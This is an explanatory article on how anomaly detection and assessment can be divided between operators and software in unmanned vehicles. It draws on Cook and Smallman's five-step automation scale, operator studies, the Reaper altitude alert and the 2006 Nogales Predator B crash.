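# Levels of automation for detecting and assessing anomalies in unmanned vehicles

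## What the operator of an unmanned vehicle does

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle that carries no crew. Its operator, whom some writers call the user, pilot or supervisor, runs it from a control station that may be a few hundred metres away or on another continent. Part of the operator's job is to notice when something is going wrong with the vehicle, its sensors, its surroundings or its mission, and to judge how much it matters. Engineers call such a departure from normal an anomaly. Software can help with both tasks or take them over entirely. A level of automation is a step on a scale that describes how a task is divided between the software and the operator.

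The work usually falls into three roles. Cook and Smallman charted these roles and their tasks while interviewing 27 experts on unmanned systems (*Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, 2013). The vehicle operator looks after the vehicle's movement, engine and other equipment, and watches for anything in its path. The sensor operator runs the camera or other payload and watches the quality of what it collects. The mission commander keeps track of the airspace, the customer's requirements and the other two operators. One person often fills two of these roles, and large teams may split them further. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes field experiments with swarms of cheap air and ground robots, in which the team settled on five roles, including a "swarm health engineer".

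### Supervisory control

Very few operators steer their vehicles by hand all the time. An autopilot, for example, repeatedly measures the aircraft's altitude, compares it with the altitude the operator set, and corrects the difference. This cycle is called a control loop. In supervisory control, a computer runs the loop while a person sets the goals, watches the results and occasionally intervenes, whereas in manual control the person acts on the task directly.

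The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five activities, in this order: planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, intervening when it goes wrong, and learning from the outcome (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*). Poor planning or instruction leaves more monitoring and intervening to do later.

Controlling a single vehicle involves several nested loops. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, place guidance and motion control at the centre, because an aircraft must be in stable flight before it can do anything else. The next loop is navigation, which covers routes, timing and areas to avoid. The outermost loop is the mission, where the operator deals with what the sensors are picking up and decides how to respond. Monitoring the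 vehicle's health applies to all three loops, and the diagram shows it with a dashed line because the operator attends to it only now and then. When the operator is busy flying or searching, it becomes what Cummings and colleagues call "a distant, secondary task". This is a problem because a fault in an inner loop makes the outer loops fail too.

Handing the inner loops to a computer frees the operator's attention for the outer ones, though the benefit may shrink when something goes wrong. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings described a small experiment in which supervisory control helped in normal conditions but slowed things down in a simulated accident, though even then it did no worse than manual control.

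### From a rising temperature to a decision

Cook and Smallman sort the operator's tasks during a mission into four groups: monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. These tasks would apply, for example, if a drone's engine temperature started to climb two hours into a flight.

Monitoring means repeatedly checking the temperature, oil level, pressure, engine speed and anything else that might matter. The readings are hard to interpret without something to compare them with, so some of the operators Cook and Smallman interviewed wrote starting values on their displays in dry-erase marker.

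Detecting an anomaly means noticing that the temperature is no longer behaving normally, even if it is still within limits. Cook and Smallman count anticipated problems as well as present ones, so an operator who notices a steady rise at cruising speed, when the reading should be flat, has detected an anomaly.

To assess the temperature rise, the operator has to judge its cause, how bad the problem could get, and whether anyone can and should fix it. The cooling system may be failing, the engine may be working hard in hot air, or the temperature sensor may be faulty. Assessing the rise is a different task from noticing it and requires different information. The operator then decides whether to throttle back, turn for home, or carry on and accept the risk.

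Software could do part of the work in any of these groups. It might watch the temperature and sound an alert, suggest a likely cause, or turn the aircraft around by itself. The level of automation can differ from one group to the next. Scales exist to describe it, including the five-step scale, from fully human to fully autonomous, that Cook and Smallman gave their experts.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

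Detection by a person and detection by a machine have the same four possible outcomes, whose names come from signal detection theory. If the engine is failing, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If the engine is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

The threshold sets how much evidence is needed to trigger an alert. A low threshold catches a failing engine early but also triggers false alarms for healthy engines on hot days. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more failures. As long as healthy and failing engines sometimes give the same reading, no threshold can eliminate both errors. That requires better evidence, such as the outside air temperature.

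The number of vehicles matters here too. If a threshold produces one false alarm per aircraft every five hours, an operator with one aircraft will hardly mind, but an operator with 15 will get three an hour, on top of any real faults.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a job uses at a given moment. Researchers can ask people to rate it or estimate it from physical signals. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) used both methods with drone pilots in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*. They fitted the pilots with a chest strap, eye-tracking glasses, a microphone and armbands, and converted the readings into a score from 0 to 100. They treated scores of 60 and above as overload and scores below 20 as underload, which is also a problem because people with too little to do stop paying attention.

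Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality control table for drone fleets, gives the usual three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. In the case of the hot engine, the operator sees the temperature, realises that the cooling has failed, and foresees that the engine will not last the flight home. Researchers often test awareness by interrupting people with questions. Adams and colleagues asked their pilots, among other things, whether they expected to change the system's status in the next few minutes.

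Automating a task may lower the operator's workload, but an operator who no longer does the task may also lose track of it.

### Why the division of tasks matters

Cummings and colleagues noted in 2007 that the Predator and the smaller Shadow, both US military drones, each required a crew of two, and that the armed forces wanted one person to run several vehicles. Using fewer operators lowers costs and reduces training. But an operator's capacity for attention does not increase with the number of vehicles. Cook and Smallman point out that control stations were already strained by supporting one vehicle at a time, and that an earlier attempt to have Predator crews handle several aircraft had limited success.

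The law is also an obstacle in US civil airspace. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, explains that one person may not pilot more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. In an August 2025 fact sheet, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, described proposed rules for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, under which "flight coordinators" would oversee aircraft and intervene if necessary. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version of the rules was still under federal review.

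A rough calculation shows what limits the ratio. *FleetScape* describes a measure called fan-out, which estimates how many drones one person can control from two quantities. Activity time is how long a vehicle keeps working usefully after the operator has dealt with it, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it. In its simplest form,

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

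If a drone can work for ten minutes after an operator attends to it for two, one operator can keep about five drones working. This estimate fails when an anomaly occurs, because the operator must unexpectedly spend much longer on one vehicle while the others wait.

### How many aircraft one person can watch

When Cummings and colleagues compared earlier experiments, they found that the largest number of vehicles one person had controlled effectively ranged from one to 12. The highest figure came from a study of cruise missiles that flew and navigated by themselves. The experiments differed in what counted as control and in how much the automation did, so the range is of little use for estimating how many vehicles one person could control in a particular system.

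The results in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) are more useful because the study separated monitoring the health of aircraft from running their missions. The researchers worked with experienced military operators in a simulated control room, and changed the displays step by step as they learned what was going wrong.

The first study dealt only with the health of the aircraft. Five reserve soldiers, each with four to seven years' experience, began with five aircraft. For each aircraft, they had to compare 13 health readings with a paper checklist of normal values, which changed with the stage of flight. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and within an hour the operators found the work exhausting. Porat and colleagues then added a mark beside each reading to show whether it was normal, 5% above or below normal, or at fault. Later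 versions condensed the marks and added other aids.

| Display | Aircraft watched | Time to notice a fault | Time to find its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and a paper checklist, one aircraft on screen at a time | 5 | Mostly late in the fault's development | 13 minutes on average |
| Marks for warnings and faults, all aircraft on screen | 5, then 10 | 5 seconds on average | No improvement |
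| One icon per aircraft on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 15–17 | About the same | No improvement |
| Graphs showing how each reading had changed over time | Up to 10 | About the same | Under 5 minutes in 95% of cases |

Simple range marks let operators notice a fault almost immediately but did not shorten the time they took to explain it. The graphs helped operators explain faults, but tracing the faults then took so much of their attention that they could watch fewer aircraft. Porat and colleagues concluded from the displays with condensed marks that one experienced operator could supervise up to about 15 aircraft. With one of those displays, operators reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th aircraft arrived.

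In the second study, ten experienced operators tracked a moving vehicle better with a linked pair of drones than with one, keeping it locked in view 42% of the time compared with 31%. But when their mission was to guard a building, follow a suspect car and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven of the ten gave up before the end. In a third study, with an easier task and extra tools, single operators managed three drones, though they missed 3% of the vehicles leaving a building, compared with 1% for teams of three. With four video feeds, they felt lost, and some ignored one of the aircraft. The limit of three drones per operator is based on these results.

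These numbers are tentative. Only five people took part, and all five used every health display over a period of months, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They had no other duties while they watched. The study reports how quickly they found faults, but not how many they missed or how many warnings were false. The contrast between 15 and three is more convincing than either number, especially since results with ground vehicles were similar. Three operators took nine seconds to spot a hazard when they both drove a robot and watched a fence. When they only watched, following five robots' cameras, they took 4.5 seconds.

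More capable automation has since let one person supervise more vehicles. Adams and colleagues tested six pilots from the delivery company Wing in a simulation with an average of 76 drones in the air. Estimated workload never reached the overload range, and it was no higher overall than with about 30 drones. They conclude that this debunks the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse, which seems too strong given that there were only six pilots and all of them did the busy session second, after practising on the lighter one. The pilots' job was also narrow. The drones took orders and made deliveries by themselves, and the pilots could do little except pause further departures or, in rare cases, order a landing. Less uniform work can overload the operator. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but with a workload that repeatedly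 crossed the overload threshold.

Even the Wing pilots had trouble with one sort of anomaly, a weather change that no alert announced. Late in each session, the experimenters changed the text of the weather report so that it called for a pause in flights. They had told the pilots roughly when to expect an update. In the lighter sessions, four of the six pilots answered a question about the system's status wrongly more than two minutes after the change. Adams and colleagues thought these pilots had not noticed the new weather or had not yet acted on it.

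## Detecting an anomaly and assessing it are different tasks

The two possible explanations for the Wing pilots' wrong answers call for different remedies. A pilot who has not noticed a change needs an alert, while a pilot who is still working out what it means needs more information about it.

Detection ends once the operator has noticed a current or expected departure from normal. Assessment covers everything after that, up to the choice of what to do. People can detect anomalies quickly but assess them slowly, as operators did in Porat and colleagues' study when their displays marked abnormal readings.

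### What an assessment covers

Cook and Smallman split assessment into whether operators should fix a fault in the vehicle and whether they can. Whether they should depends on how severe the fault is and on the risk to the vehicle, its sensors, the mission and anything nearby if the flight continues as planned. Whether they can depends on the vehicle's condition, how far it may stray from its path, how much mission time is left, and whether a correction is possible at little risk and cost. Operators also have to find out the cause, how urgent the problem is, and whether it will correct itself.

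These judgements can conflict. A small leak in an engine's cooling system is a minor fault at first, but it will get worse and nobody can repair it in flight, so the operator may have to abandon the mission while the engine is still running well. An engine with no leak may reach the same temperature while climbing in warm air and cool down once the aircraft levels off, in which case turning back would waste the flight.

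When a reading is rising steadily, the operator can estimate how long is left before it reaches its limit:

time left = (limit − current reading) ÷ rate of rise.

An engine at 100°C that is heating by 2°C a minute will reach its 120°C limit in ten minutes if the rate stays steady. If the flight home takes 25 minutes, turning back is not enough. The operator must also slow the heating, perhaps by throttling back, or find somewhere closer to land.

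Other roles require different judgements. A sensor operator with blurred video has to decide how bad the picture is and how far to trust an interpretation of it. A mission commander may have to weigh the importance of the remaining tasks against the chance of losing the vehicle.

### Why the two tasks are different problems for software

Engineers who build health-monitoring systems for machinery divide the work slightly differently. In *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM*, McDonnell, Balfe and colleagues (2014) describe three parts. Fault detection shows whether something is going wrong, and usually which component is at fault. Diagnosis identifies the nature of the fault. Prognosis estimates whether a fault is coming, how soon it will occur and how likely it is. Prognosis can therefore help the operator detect a problem before it happens, or assess one by estimating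 how much time is left to deal with it.

A common detection method uses a model to estimate what a reading should be under current conditions. The software subtracts this estimate from the actual reading and raises an alert if the difference, called the residual, exceeds a threshold. If the estimate is 85°C at the current throttle setting and air temperature, an engine at 100°C has a residual of 15 degrees. Another method compares the spread of the residuals with their spread in normal operation.

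Diagnosis is a classification problem, in which software matches a pattern of readings to one of several known fault types. This requires knowing what each fault looks like, whereas detection can work from a good description of normal operation. Records of failures are often scarce, and McDonnell and colleagues point out that this is especially true for critical components. A previously unseen fault may still produce a large residual and trigger an alert, but a classifier that can choose only among known faults will misidentify it.

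The errors differ too. Detection can produce false alarms and misses, diagnosis can identify the wrong fault, and prognosis can get the time of failure wrong. A system that detects 95% of faults and correctly explains 80% of those it detects would give the operator a correct explanation for only 76% of all faults. Someone told that the system is "95% reliable" could easily trust its explanations too much.

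McDonnell and colleagues list three possible responses to a factory alarm: ignore it, stop the equipment, or investigate while the equipment keeps running. Ignoring a real fault may lead to an accident, and stopping for a false alarm wastes production. A ground vehicle's operator often has the same three options. An aircraft's operator cannot stop it in mid-air, so they usually have to assess the anomaly while the fault develops.

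### Where the tasks fit among the four stages of automation

The best-known framework for dividing work between people and automation is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It distinguishes four kinds of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different level.

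Cook and Smallman note that their four task groups "roughly" match this framework. The table shows where the match is loose.

| Task | What it involves when an engine overheats | Stage of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Reading the temperature, oil pressure and engine speed | Acquiring information |
| Detect | Comparing the temperature with what is normal | Acquiring and analysing information |
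| Assess | Working out the cause, the time left and the possible remedies | Analysing information, and part of choosing an action |
| Decide | Choosing to throttle back, turn for home or carry on | Choosing an action |
| No matching task | Moving the throttle | Carrying out the action |

Detection needs some analysis, because a reading is abnormal only by comparison with something else. Noticing a problem before it happens takes more analysis, since it involves prediction. Assessment is mostly analysis, but judging whether a fault can be fixed at low risk requires considering the possible fixes, which is part of choosing an action. Cook and Smallman's tasks end with the decision, so none corresponds to the last stage.

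A system described as having highly automated information analysis might only flag a hot engine, or it might also trace the heat to a failing pump and estimate how long the engine will last. The second system leaves the operator with far less to do, so a useful description has to give the levels of automation for detection and assessment separately.

### The Reaper's altitude alert

On the MQ-9 Reaper, a large military drone, automation detects altitude deviations but leaves the pilot to assess them. Cook and Smallman report that pilots receive an alert when the aircraft is "not close to assigned altitude". The aircraft may be in "speed preference mode", in which it temporarily disregards altitude, and it will return to the right height without any action from the pilot. Alternatively, the speed lever in the control station may not be fully forward, a setting that saves fuel, and the aircraft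 will not correct itself.

The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to look up several other pieces of information on separate displays to tell which one applies. The system already has this information but does not combine it with the alert. Software that checked the flight mode and lever position could show the likely explanation alongside the alert.

Raising the threshold would not help, because the pilot would get fewer warnings of both kinds and still have no way to tell them apart.

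Whether the self-correcting case is a false alarm also depends on how "normal" is defined. If normal means being close to the assigned altitude, the aircraft has departed from normal and the alert is a hit, although a useless one. If normal means doing what the current mode requires, nothing is wrong and the alert is false. Two manufacturers could therefore count the same alerts differently and report very different false-alarm rates.

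### The crash near Nogales

An aircraft of the same type, also known as the Predator B, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection. It came down within 100 yards of a house, but no one was injured. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from recorded data and interviews. Its *Brief of Accident* (2007) shows that people in the control station noticed signs of trouble almost at once but misunderstood them.

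The station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Both had a lever whose function differed between them. On the console controlling the aircraft, the forward position let fuel into the engine and the middle position cut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the lens iris and usually sat in the middle.

When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match the levers first, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. The transfer shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

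Four seconds after the transfer, "Engine Out Detected" appeared on the console's lower display. There was also an audible warning. The pilot noticed the aircraft was not holding its altitude but did not know why. According to a technician in the room, the pilot said the second console had frozen as well. The technician had heard the warning tone and thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

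They responded as if they had lost control of a healthy aircraft. The technician switched off the ground equipment that sent it commands so that it would begin its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route until contact resumed. Without engine power, it could not climb. It sank too low for the ground station's line-of-sight radio link, and attempts to regain contact failed.

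The automation had detected the engine failure and identified it correctly, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains why this did not help. Engine readings normally turned red on the pilot's main display when they fell too low, but the second console was not showing them because a camera operator does not use them. The lower display showed a lot of information, including several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by priority. The same tone sounded for every fault. Nothing on the console linked the engine failure to the position of the lever.

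Recorded data later showed that the second console had been working. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. An instructor who arrived shortly after the technician had cut the link looked at the console and correctly said that the controls were in the wrong position, but by then it was too late. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew flying a very similar aircraft had also lost their engine after switching positions, but had restarted it.

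The pilot's experience and the station's history of lockups may have made the wrong explanation, a second frozen screen, seem more likely than an engine failure. He had flown the Predator B for only 27 hours, compared with 519 on the earlier Predator A, whose console had no such lever to match. The station's log listed 16 lockups involving this aircraft in less than five months.

The NTSB announced at its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* that the probable cause of the crash was the pilot's failure to follow the checklist, together with the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. The alerts alone were therefore not to blame, but the investigators still recommended clearer warnings of critical faults, presented in order of urgency.

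### Alerts "of concern"

Ranking warnings by urgency involves some assessment as well as detection. An engine failure belongs above a lost satellite link because of what is likely to happen next. Engineers can make this judgement in advance and give the software a fixed ranking. The Reaper's altitude alert is harder to rank because its urgency depends on the cause.

Some automation goes further and withholds alerts that seem unimportant. At the more automated end of Cook and Smallman's five-step scale, detection software selects the out-of-range values that are "of concern". They classify this as detection, but a hot engine is of concern only if the heat is severe, lasting or dangerous to the mission, and these judgements make up an assessment. An operator who delegates this kind of detection therefore also delegates part of the assessment.

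The boundary between detecting and assessing is blurred, because every alert arguably involves a judgement of this kind. An engineer who sets an alert at 115°C has presumably done so because hotter engines are liable to damage. But there is still a difference between someone choosing a limit before the flight and software evaluating a particular engine during it. One test is whether the software would produce the same alerts if it had only a description of normal and a fixed threshold, with no information about causes or consequences. If it would, it is only detecting.

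Filtering out the altitude alert when a Reaper is in speed preference mode would spare the pilot a pointless search, but it could also conceal a real emergency that occurred in that mode. In the Nogales crash, the log records a "Speed Priority Warning" 51 seconds after the pilot switched consoles, when the engine had already stopped. If this warning refers to the same mode, or a similar one, the filter would have suppressed the altitude alert on the assumption that the loss of altitude would correct itself. Showing the alert with its probable explanation would be safer, because the pilot could still notice if the explanation was wrong.

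The absence of an alert also becomes harder to interpret, because it may mean that every reading is normal or that the software has dismissed an abnormal one. A record of dismissed alerts would let the operator check, and would help investigators determine after an accident whether the software missed the fault or dismissed it. A lower threshold or a better sensor may fix the first problem but would not fix the second.

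Proposals for unmanned boats combine the tasks even more closely. Berenbaum (2022), in *The Route to Autonomous Control*, imagines a boat whose software detects that the level in a cooling-water tank is slowly falling. The software assumes there is a leak, isolates the tank, switches to a reserve and reports to the operator. The assumption serves as the assessment, and it could be wrong because a faulty level sensor might produce the same readings. In that case, the boat would lose the use of a sound tank.

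Berenbaum, an engineer at the defence company L3Harris, presents this as a direction for development and gives no test results. Under the proposal, a person would assess at least whether a damaged boat is worth recovering. That depends on the value of the boat and its data, how far away it is, and whether the ship controlling it is in battle.

### Watching trends instead of waiting for alarms

An operator can begin assessing a problem before any alarm sounds. In *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) draw on interviews with unmanned-systems experts and with staff at an oil refinery and a chemical plant to compare reactive and proactive monitoring. In reactive monitoring, operators respond to alarms and diagnose problems after they appear, often under time pressure and while more alarms arrive. In proactive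 monitoring, operators start with an expectation, such as that the process is stable, and choose a few indicators that would show if it were wrong. They then look for small deviations, predict where these will lead and act early.

Suppose the overheating engine's temperature starts at 90°C and rises by two degrees a minute towards its limit of 120°C. An alert set at 115°C sounds after 12.5 minutes, which leaves the operator 2.5 minutes to find the cause and respond. An operator who spots the trend at 100°C has 10 minutes, or 7.5 minutes more.

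Smallman and Cook list only one disadvantage of proactive monitoring, which is that an operator who watches the wrong indicators may notice a problem later. Their comparison is somewhat lopsided because it sets reactive monitoring as people practise it against an ideal form of proactive monitoring. Watching trends also takes attention, and an operator with 15 aircraft has little to spare for each.

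Better displays might reduce this problem. Most control stations show current values, so operators have to remember earlier ones to see a trend. Smallman and Cook's solution for industrial plants was the Trendicon, a small symbol that summarises one reading's recent behaviour. A bar shows how far the reading is above or below normal, a triangle shows which way it is moving, and a bold outline means it is getting worse. The symbol stays grey until the reading reaches an alarm level, then turns yellow or red. Operators can therefore see a reading moving towards its limits before it reaches them, and can open the full graph to investigate.

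They designed a Contextualized Trend Board for military operators who supervise several missions. Each row represents a mission and shows its schedule, importance, risk level and main indicators, along with relevant circumstances and possible courses of action. In their example, a communications mission has a large red bar for risk. A red mark beside one indicator shows that the software predicts the mission's resilience will become critical, and another column lists the weather as a possible cause.

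The board is meant to help with both tasks, but it does so by automating part of the assessment. The software makes the prediction and factors the weather into the indicators before the operator sees them. If the software misjudges the effect of the weather, the operator may not notice the problem without opening the more detailed displays.

Both designs were prototypes, and Smallman and Cook report no tests of how well people detected or assessed faults with them. They do cite experiments on related displays. People monitoring naval airspace did much better when software picked out the important changes than when they had only a live picture, although they underestimated how much it helped. An instant-replay tool made them do worse. In another experiment, people preferred realistic three-dimensional icons of aircraft but identified the aircraft faster and more accurately from simpler symbols.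 These results support showing changes explicitly and not relying on operators' opinions of a new display. Porat and colleagues tested trend displays for drones more directly. Their graphs of health readings sped up diagnosis but reduced the number of aircraft that operators watched.

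## The five steps from fully human to fully autonomous

Cook and Smallman's five-step scale describes how much of a task the software does and how much say the operator keeps. They adapted it from scales that researchers had written for engineers and kept it simple enough for pilots and camera operators to use in an interview.

### How Cook and Smallman ran the interviews

The job of supervising several vehicles and missions at once did not exist yet, so Cook and Smallman could not watch anyone doing it. They assumed the core tasks would stay the same even if the methods changed, and asked people who already did those tasks how to divide them.

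The 27 experts came from a Navy exercise, a military test site, a commercial drone company and an Air Force training centre. The interviews took four months in 2012. Twenty-two of the experts had worked as vehicle operators, 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders, so many had done more than one of these jobs. Their experience ranged from one to 14 years.

Six of the experts helped build the list of tasks. Cook and Smallman drafted a table with a row for each role and columns for monitoring, detecting, assessing and deciding. For example, one cell covered detecting problems with the vehicle's health, and another covered detecting events that might leave the customer dissatisfied. They used sticky notes on butcher paper so that the experts would feel free to rearrange the draft. An expert on unmanned boats commented remotely, and then five people from the test site helped revise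 it. The table covered only the mission itself, not planning, take-off or landing.

Thirteen experts from the drone company then sorted the tasks by level of automation. The interviewers explained the scale with supermarket checkouts, so that the experts would understand it before thinking about the details of drone technology. They described how a machine might help scan and add up the groceries at each step, and discussed the effects on speed, accuracy and customer service. Next they worked through one real task, detecting problems with a vehicle's health, at all five steps.

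The experts highlighted each task on large printed copies of the task table, using one colour per step. They did this once for current practice and once for the ideal arrangement in about 20 years. They chose with the help of a short list of considerations, such as how serious a failure would be.

Finally, eight Air Force trainers considered what a person would need to know about an anomaly that software had flagged. They wanted to see its general type and severity immediately. They were willing to look up other details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and how long it would probably continue. Severity is part of assessment, so the trainers wanted each alert to include some assessment.

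### What the experts wanted

The experts marked the great majority of current tasks as fully human, including all of the mission commander's tasks. They placed some of the vehicle and sensor operators' tasks, such as sorting readings into alert categories, at step 2. They marked a few tasks as autonomous, such as keeping the camera steady.

For the future, they used all five steps. They wanted much more automation for detection and assessment, especially for vehicles and sensors. They wanted people more involved in choosing what to do, in many of the mission commander's tasks, and in critical events. For detection, they differed mainly on whether the operator should approve the software's selection of alerts, be able to veto it, or have no say. This suggests they mostly expected software to do the selecting.

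The account of current practice is fairly believable because the experts were describing work they knew. Cook and Smallman also cite a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board found that unmanned systems made too little use of automation that already worked, including software for detecting faults.

The answers about the future are weaker evidence. They came from thirteen experts at one company, and Cook and Smallman do not discuss how much the experts disagreed. The instructions may also have shaped the answers. The interviewers asked the experts to assume dramatically better automation, and told them that a human supervisor would always be critical because even the best software could not handle some events. People who accept both assumptions will probably want more automation but still want a person in charge of critical events.

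Cook and Smallman did not measure performance at any step. They asked the experts about tasks and information rather than which screen designs they liked, because their display experiments had shown that preferences can mislead. But how much say an operator should have is also a matter of preference, and experts could be wrong about that too. The study is more useful for its definitions than as evidence that any step works best.

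### The five steps for detection

Cook and Smallman define the steps for one task, detecting problems with a vehicle's health. The definitions refer to out-of-range values, which are readings outside normal limits, such as an engine temperature that is too high.

At step 1, *fully human*, operators watch the readings themselves and are responsible for finding every problem. The control station displays the engine temperature but does not flag it.

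Step 2, *human delegated*, adds an alert for every out-of-range value. The software only compares readings with limits, so the operator still "must review all alerts and decide which ones warrant attention".

At step 3, *human supervised*, the software alerts the operator to some of the out-of-range values, and the operator approves or dismisses each one. Cook and Smallman compare this to management by consent, in which nothing takes effect until a person agrees. Their paper gives no rule for choosing these values, though their conference slides call them the "most critical deviations".

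At step 4, *nearly autonomous*, the software selects the values "of concern", and the operator can dismiss alerts "within a given time period". This resembles management by exception, in which the software's choice takes effect unless a person objects. The definition doesn't specify the length of the period.

At step 5, *fully autonomous*, the software makes the same kind of selection, and the operator can neither review nor dismiss it.

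An alert that is not dismissed counts as a detected anomaly and moves on to the next task, which the operator or other software may perform. Even when detection is fully autonomous, the operator may therefore still have to work out why an engine is overheating, but cannot dismiss the alert.

The table compares the steps from the operator's side.

| Step | What the operator sees | If the operator does nothing | Who has the last word | Deadline for responding |
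|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully human | Readings without alerts | The anomaly goes undetected | Operator | None |
| 2. Human delegated | An alert for every out-of-range value | The alerts wait for review | Operator | None |
| 3. Human supervised | Alerts for a selection of values | The alerts wait for approval | Operator, for the values shown | None |
| 4. Nearly autonomous | Alerts for a selection of values, with time to object | The selection stands | Operator until time runs out, for the values shown | Yes |
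| 5. Fully autonomous | Possibly the result, with no way to change it | The selection stands | Software | None, because there is nothing to respond to |

Cook and Smallman do not say what happens at steps 2 and 3 to alerts that the operator never gets to. In the table, these alerts are assumed to stay open, because the operator is supposed to review or approve them. At steps 3 and 4, the software's decision to leave out a value is final.

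Approval can be urgent even without a formal deadline. If an engine will fail in 10 minutes, an alert that waits 11 minutes for approval is no better than a missed detection.

### Ignoring an alert and having no part in the task

An operator at step 5 cannot act on an alert. Afterwards, this can look the same as an operator ignoring an alert they could have acted on, because the record may show an alert and no response in both cases.

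Suppose an engine alert sounds while the operator is busy with another aircraft. At steps 2 and 3, the alert stays open and unconfirmed. At step 4, if the operator doesn't respond before the time runs out, the system proceeds as if the operator had agreed with the alert. At step 5, the system decides on its own, whether or not the operator is busy.

The difference between steps 4 and 5 matters when a false alarm causes trouble, such as an unnecessary flight home. At step 4, the operator might have dismissed the alarm if given a longer time limit or a lighter workload. At step 5, neither would have helped, and engineers would have to improve the software.

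A system can also offer a veto that the operator has no time to use. If 12 alerts arrive together at step 4, and the operator has 30 seconds to object and needs 10 seconds to check each alert, the operator can check only three. In practice, the system handles the other nine much as it would at step 5.

Conversely, an operator who has no part in detection may still have a role in the rest of the job. For example, one who cannot dismiss an engine alert may still decide whether the vehicle turns back. Even if the operator chooses to carry on, the system will continue to treat the engine as faulty, and other software may act on that.

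### The same steps for assessment

Cook and Smallman spell out the five steps only for detection and extend them to assessment in a single sentence. A person can judge alone whether an anomaly can and should be fixed, or software can make the assessment while the person reviews, approves or rejects its work, or takes no part.

The next table fills in that outline by analogy with detection. The details, including the full list of explanations at step 2 and the time limit at step 4, are extrapolations. The example is again the overheating engine.

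| Step | What the operator sees | If the operator does nothing | Who has the last word | Deadline for responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully human | The alert and the readings | The overheating stays unexplained | Operator | None |
| 2. Human delegated | Every explanation that fits the readings, with possible remedies | The explanations wait for review | Operator | None |
| 3. Human supervised | A proposed assessment, such as a failing pump that nobody can fix in flight | The proposal waits for approval | Operator | None |
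| 4. Nearly autonomous | A proposed assessment, with time to object | The software's assessment stands | Operator until time runs out | Yes |
| 5. Fully autonomous | Possibly the result, with no way to change it | The software's assessment stands | Software | None, because there is nothing to respond to |

Detection and assessment differ when the operator disagrees with the software. Dismissing a false alarm finishes the detection task for that alert, but if the operator rejects a wrong explanation for an overheating engine, somebody still has to find the right one. An operator with a veto over assessments therefore needs access to the readings and enough time to do the assessment alone. Ten seconds might be enough to recognise a false alarm but not to diagnose a cooling fault.

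Omissions are also easier to notice in assessment than in detection. If detection software leaves out an overheating engine, the operator may have no reason to look at it. During assessment, the operator already knows that the engine is overheating and may notice that none of the explanations fits if the software leaves out the correct one.

An assessment also has several parts that may call for different steps, and a single step number would hide those differences. For example, software might estimate the time left without any review, while the operator alone judges whether the mission is worth the risk of losing the aircraft.

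### Following 100 values through the steps

An invented example shows how each step affects detection errors. Over one shift, 100 readings from a group of drones go out of range. Five come from serious faults. The other 95 have harmless causes, such as a brief spike while climbing, and an alert for any of them counts as a false alarm.

At step 2, the software flags all 100 values. At steps 3 to 5, it uses a filter that picks 12 of them, including four of the five serious ones. The filter therefore produces four hits, eight false alarms and one miss, and it correctly leaves out 87 harmless values.

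The next table compares a careful operator, who judges every alert correctly and in time, with one who never responds.

| Step | Alerts | Result with a careful operator | Result with no response | Serious values never shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Human delegated | 100 | 5 serious values accepted, 95 false alarms dismissed | 100 alerts waiting | 0 |
| 3. Human supervised | 12 | 4 serious values accepted, 8 false alarms dismissed | 12 alerts waiting | 1 |
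| 4. Nearly autonomous | 12 | 4 serious values stand, 8 false alarms dismissed | 4 serious values and 8 false alarms stand | 1 |
| 5. Fully autonomous | 12 selected | No response possible | 4 serious values and 8 false alarms stand | 1 |

If each alert takes ten seconds to review, the filter cuts review time from almost 17 minutes for 100 alerts to two minutes for 12. It also makes each alert more informative, because one in three is serious instead of one in 20.

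The fifth serious value is not among the 12 alerts, so operators at steps 3 and 4 cannot find it by approving or dismissing them. Even if they judge every alert correctly, they will remove all eight false alarms but find only four of the five faults.

The operator's review can only reduce the number of faults caught. The software catches four by itself at step 5, and an operator who wrongly dismisses one of them at step 3 or 4 reduces that to three. Approval and veto are useful in detection because they remove false alarms, which matters if each one might send a drone home unnecessarily. A designer who is mainly worried about missed faults needs a better filter, or one that shows more values.

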